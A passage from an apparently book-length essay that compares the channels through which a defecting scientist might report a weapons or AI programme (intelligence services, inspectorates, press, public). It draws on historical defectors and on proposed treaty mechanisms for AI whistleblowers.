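The table compares six possible recipients. The last column assumes that she tells the truth.

| Recipient | Who controls the account afterwards | How it can be checked | Safety or a rival's advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | The service and the governments it shares with | Long interviews, satellite images, other informants, all out of public view | Safety if its government has given up the weapon; otherwise often a rival's advantage |
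| International inspectorate | Its staff, within limits that member states set | Visits, samples, documents | Mostly safety, though staff may pass secrets to their own governments |
| Legislature | Its members; everyone after a public hearing | Open questioning by opposing parties | Safety if it leads to controls, a rival's advantage if it leads to a build-up |
| Press | Editors until publication, then nobody | Reporters, outside experts, the accused state's response | Safety if she leaves out methods; rivals can read everything |
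| Scientific colleagues | Nobody | Expert judgement of whether it is plausible | Safety if they alert someone who can act; a rival's advantage if they do similar work |
| Home public | Censors at first, then nobody | People's own experience of the harm | Mostly safety |

Of the recipients on the list, only an intelligence service can routinely offer a new home and protection as well as a hearing. But the leaver loses almost all control over what she tells it. Curveball complained that the Germans had broken an agreement not to pass his information to other countries, according to DefenceTalk. An honest witness would have had the same complaint. The service also works for a government that may want the weapon for itself, which matters most if she objected to the technology and not just to the state building it.

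An inspectorate such as UNSCOM is usually better for exposing a treaty breach, because it can go and look and answers to more than one government. But it offers a leaver less protection and can investigate only what its mandate covers. It can also be caught up in rivalry between governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Iraq. A government can also ignore inspectors whose findings don't match its expectations. In the months before the 2003 invasion, UN inspectors were back in Iraq while the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, was saying that defectors, not inspectors, had found things there. *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls ignoring them a fatal mistake. No such inspectorate exists yet for AI.

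A legislature can question a witness in public, as the US Congress did with Alibek in 1998, and members who distrust the government have a reason to look for weak points. But legislators often cannot check technical claims or see secret evidence. In July 2002 Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, told a Senate committee that Iraq could have enough enriched uranium for three bombs by 2005. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons work since 1991. Kamel had called Hamza "a professional liar" in the UNSCOM interview seven years before the testimony, but the record of that interview was not public.

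Newspapers can move quickly, but good ones check for hoaxes first, and the delay can leave a source exposed. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona, took photographs of the plant to the *Sunday Times* in London. The paper had nuclear physicists question him and examine the pictures before it published. The checking took weeks, during which Israeli agents lured him to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel, where he spent eighteen years in prison. In 1995 the same newspaper ran a story about Hamza's disappearance that was false and relied on fake documents, according to the left-wing British paper *Morning Star*.

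Scientific colleagues are the best judges of whether an account makes technical sense, and they can vouch for someone they know, as Ladenburg did when he forwarded the warning that Reiche had carried from Berlin. But an account can make technical sense and still be false, as Curveball's was, and colleagues have no power to inspect anything. In AI, many of them also work for competing companies, so an engineer who explains her worries to a colleague may be revealing her old employer's methods to a rival.

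The home public has the best claim to know about harm done to it, and it may be able to confirm part of the story. If the engineer published the hospitals' names and the dates of the deaths, relatives could compare them with what doctors had told them. Censors would probably remove her account quickly, but copies can circulate among emigrants and come back through private messages. Kamel thought publicity put pressure on the government even from abroad, and told UNSCOM that the government would return to its old policies if he stopped making public statements for three weeks.

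She could combine these choices by leaving her full written account with a lawyer and giving the relevant parts to an inspectorate and a newspaper. If a government later quoted only the part that suited it, as Washington did with Kamel, she or the lawyer could publish the rest. Having the original in her own words would also make her claims harder to exaggerate.

### A warning without a recipe

A leaver can warn people that a danger exists, and say what it is for, who is responsible and how it has already gone wrong, without helping anyone reproduce it. The engineer can report that the army's drones attack people without human approval but leave out how they choose targets. Mirzayanov and Fyodorov made the same distinction in their 1992 article.

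People tend to believe detail. A vague warning sounds like gossip, so a witness who wants officials to take her seriously may feel that she has to explain the design. Curveball's case suggests that a design may prove little and still be dangerous to share. FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* reports that the biological weapons expert Milton Leitenberg noticed a reference in an internal CIA memo to American contractors copying the design Curveball described and finding that "it works". If the memo was right, the contractors had learned a working method from a false story, and had shown that such a factory could be built but not that Iraq had built one.

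The most useful details are ones that others can check but can't use to build anything, such as a laboratory's address, the names of its suppliers, the date of an accident, and the false explanation staff had to give visitors. UNSCOM made progress with the Iraqi government by using import records for growth medium. Those records showed that Iraq was probably growing bacteria on a large scale, but they would not have helped anyone make a weapon.

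A scientist can ask of each thing she might disclose whether it would help the recipient find or stop the danger, and whether it would help someone copy it. In the engineer's case, she can disclose the software version in the hospitals, since an inspector needs it and a rival could do nothing with it. She should withhold the model's weights, because the hospitals can switch the system off without them. Details of a fault that attackers could exploit in hospitals all over the world would help both the people repairing it and the attackers, so she should tell only those who can repair it, at least until they have had time to do so.

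Even a bare warning can help a rival a little, because other laboratories learn from it that the technology works and is worth funding. The leaver can reduce this risk by reporting the programme's failures and limits along with its successes. If the drones often attack the wrong people, saying so makes the warning more urgent and the weapon less attractive. The most alarming version of her account may get the most attention, but it is also the most likely to start an arms race.

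### Making reports part of a treaty

A scientist who reports her own government to a rival is usually considered a traitor at home. Some scientists have therefore proposed that governments agree in advance to let their citizens report arms-control violations. Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb programme, described such a system in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961). In this story about how the world might disarm, people can earn large rewards by reporting secret weapons. Rotblat later proposed a law requiring citizens to report to an international authority and not to their own government. Under such a law, a scientist would not have to choose between obeying her country and warning the world, at least on paper. None of the main arms-control treaties adopted the idea.

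Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed something similar for agreements to limit AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written with an agreement between the United States and China in mind, they suggested guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and giving them ways to report that work even under intense state surveillance. They also suggested letting international inspectors interview staff, with guarantees of the staff's safety. They thought both measures feasible in less than a year, while most of the technical methods they considered, such as chips that prove their location, would need years of research.

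Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described how a scheme for reporting violations might work. They doubted that encrypted messages would protect someone whom the state was filming or whose computer it had tampered with. In their scheme, the agreement would require employers to send relevant staff regularly to a nearby building that the other side had secured. Every visit would last the same time, so that someone who reported a violation would not stand out. An employee could use a computer there to check whether her employer's official statements about her work were true, while representatives of both sides sat where they could not see the screen. Both governments would agree beforehand what she might reveal, which would not include copies of models, data or code, so the treaty itself would separate warnings from technical instructions.

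The scheme depends on how many people would know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 per cent. If a government needed only ten people for the secret work, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent, or to about 1 per cent if it picked ten very loyal people, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and add that AI may reduce the number of human staff needed. A government could also defeat the scheme by hiding the purpose of the work from most of its staff, as Biopreparat did.

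A further problem in a closed state is that the same threats affect everyone at once. Iraq is the best test so far. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, and to take them and their families abroad to do so. By early March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had agreed on the inspectors' terms. Nobody had been interviewed abroad when the war began. There were no weapons to hide, so the other 28 may have been frightened of their government, or of being thought disloyal. Inspectors in a closed state should therefore not treat a refusal to talk as evidence of a violation.

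For a scientist in a closed state, the most valuable part of these proposals is the routine visit, because she would not have to leave the country or ask for a meeting. Asylum helps only if she can get out, so an agreement would have to override exit bans and travel approval for her and her family. Otherwise the government could let her go to an interview and keep her children at home. The government could also work out who had reported a secret known to only ten people, however carefully the inspectors hid her name.

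*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each check the other's compliance partly through their own intelligence services. Its commentary says a further agreement may be needed to make AI whistleblowing a legal ground for claiming persecution, which would help whistleblowers apply for refugee status. That would benefit an engineer who had reached another country. But unless the treaty also protected people who spoke to foreign intelligence services, an engineer in Beijing who helped the Americans verify China's compliance could still face prosecution at home for spying.

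No such agreement is in force, so a scientist who wants to report a dangerous AI project has to rely on existing recipients. Baker and colleagues think anonymous internet tools such as Tor may be enough for people whom nobody is watching closely. Such tools may suit a junior employee better than a well-known researcher on a travel list, although the researcher is likely to know more.
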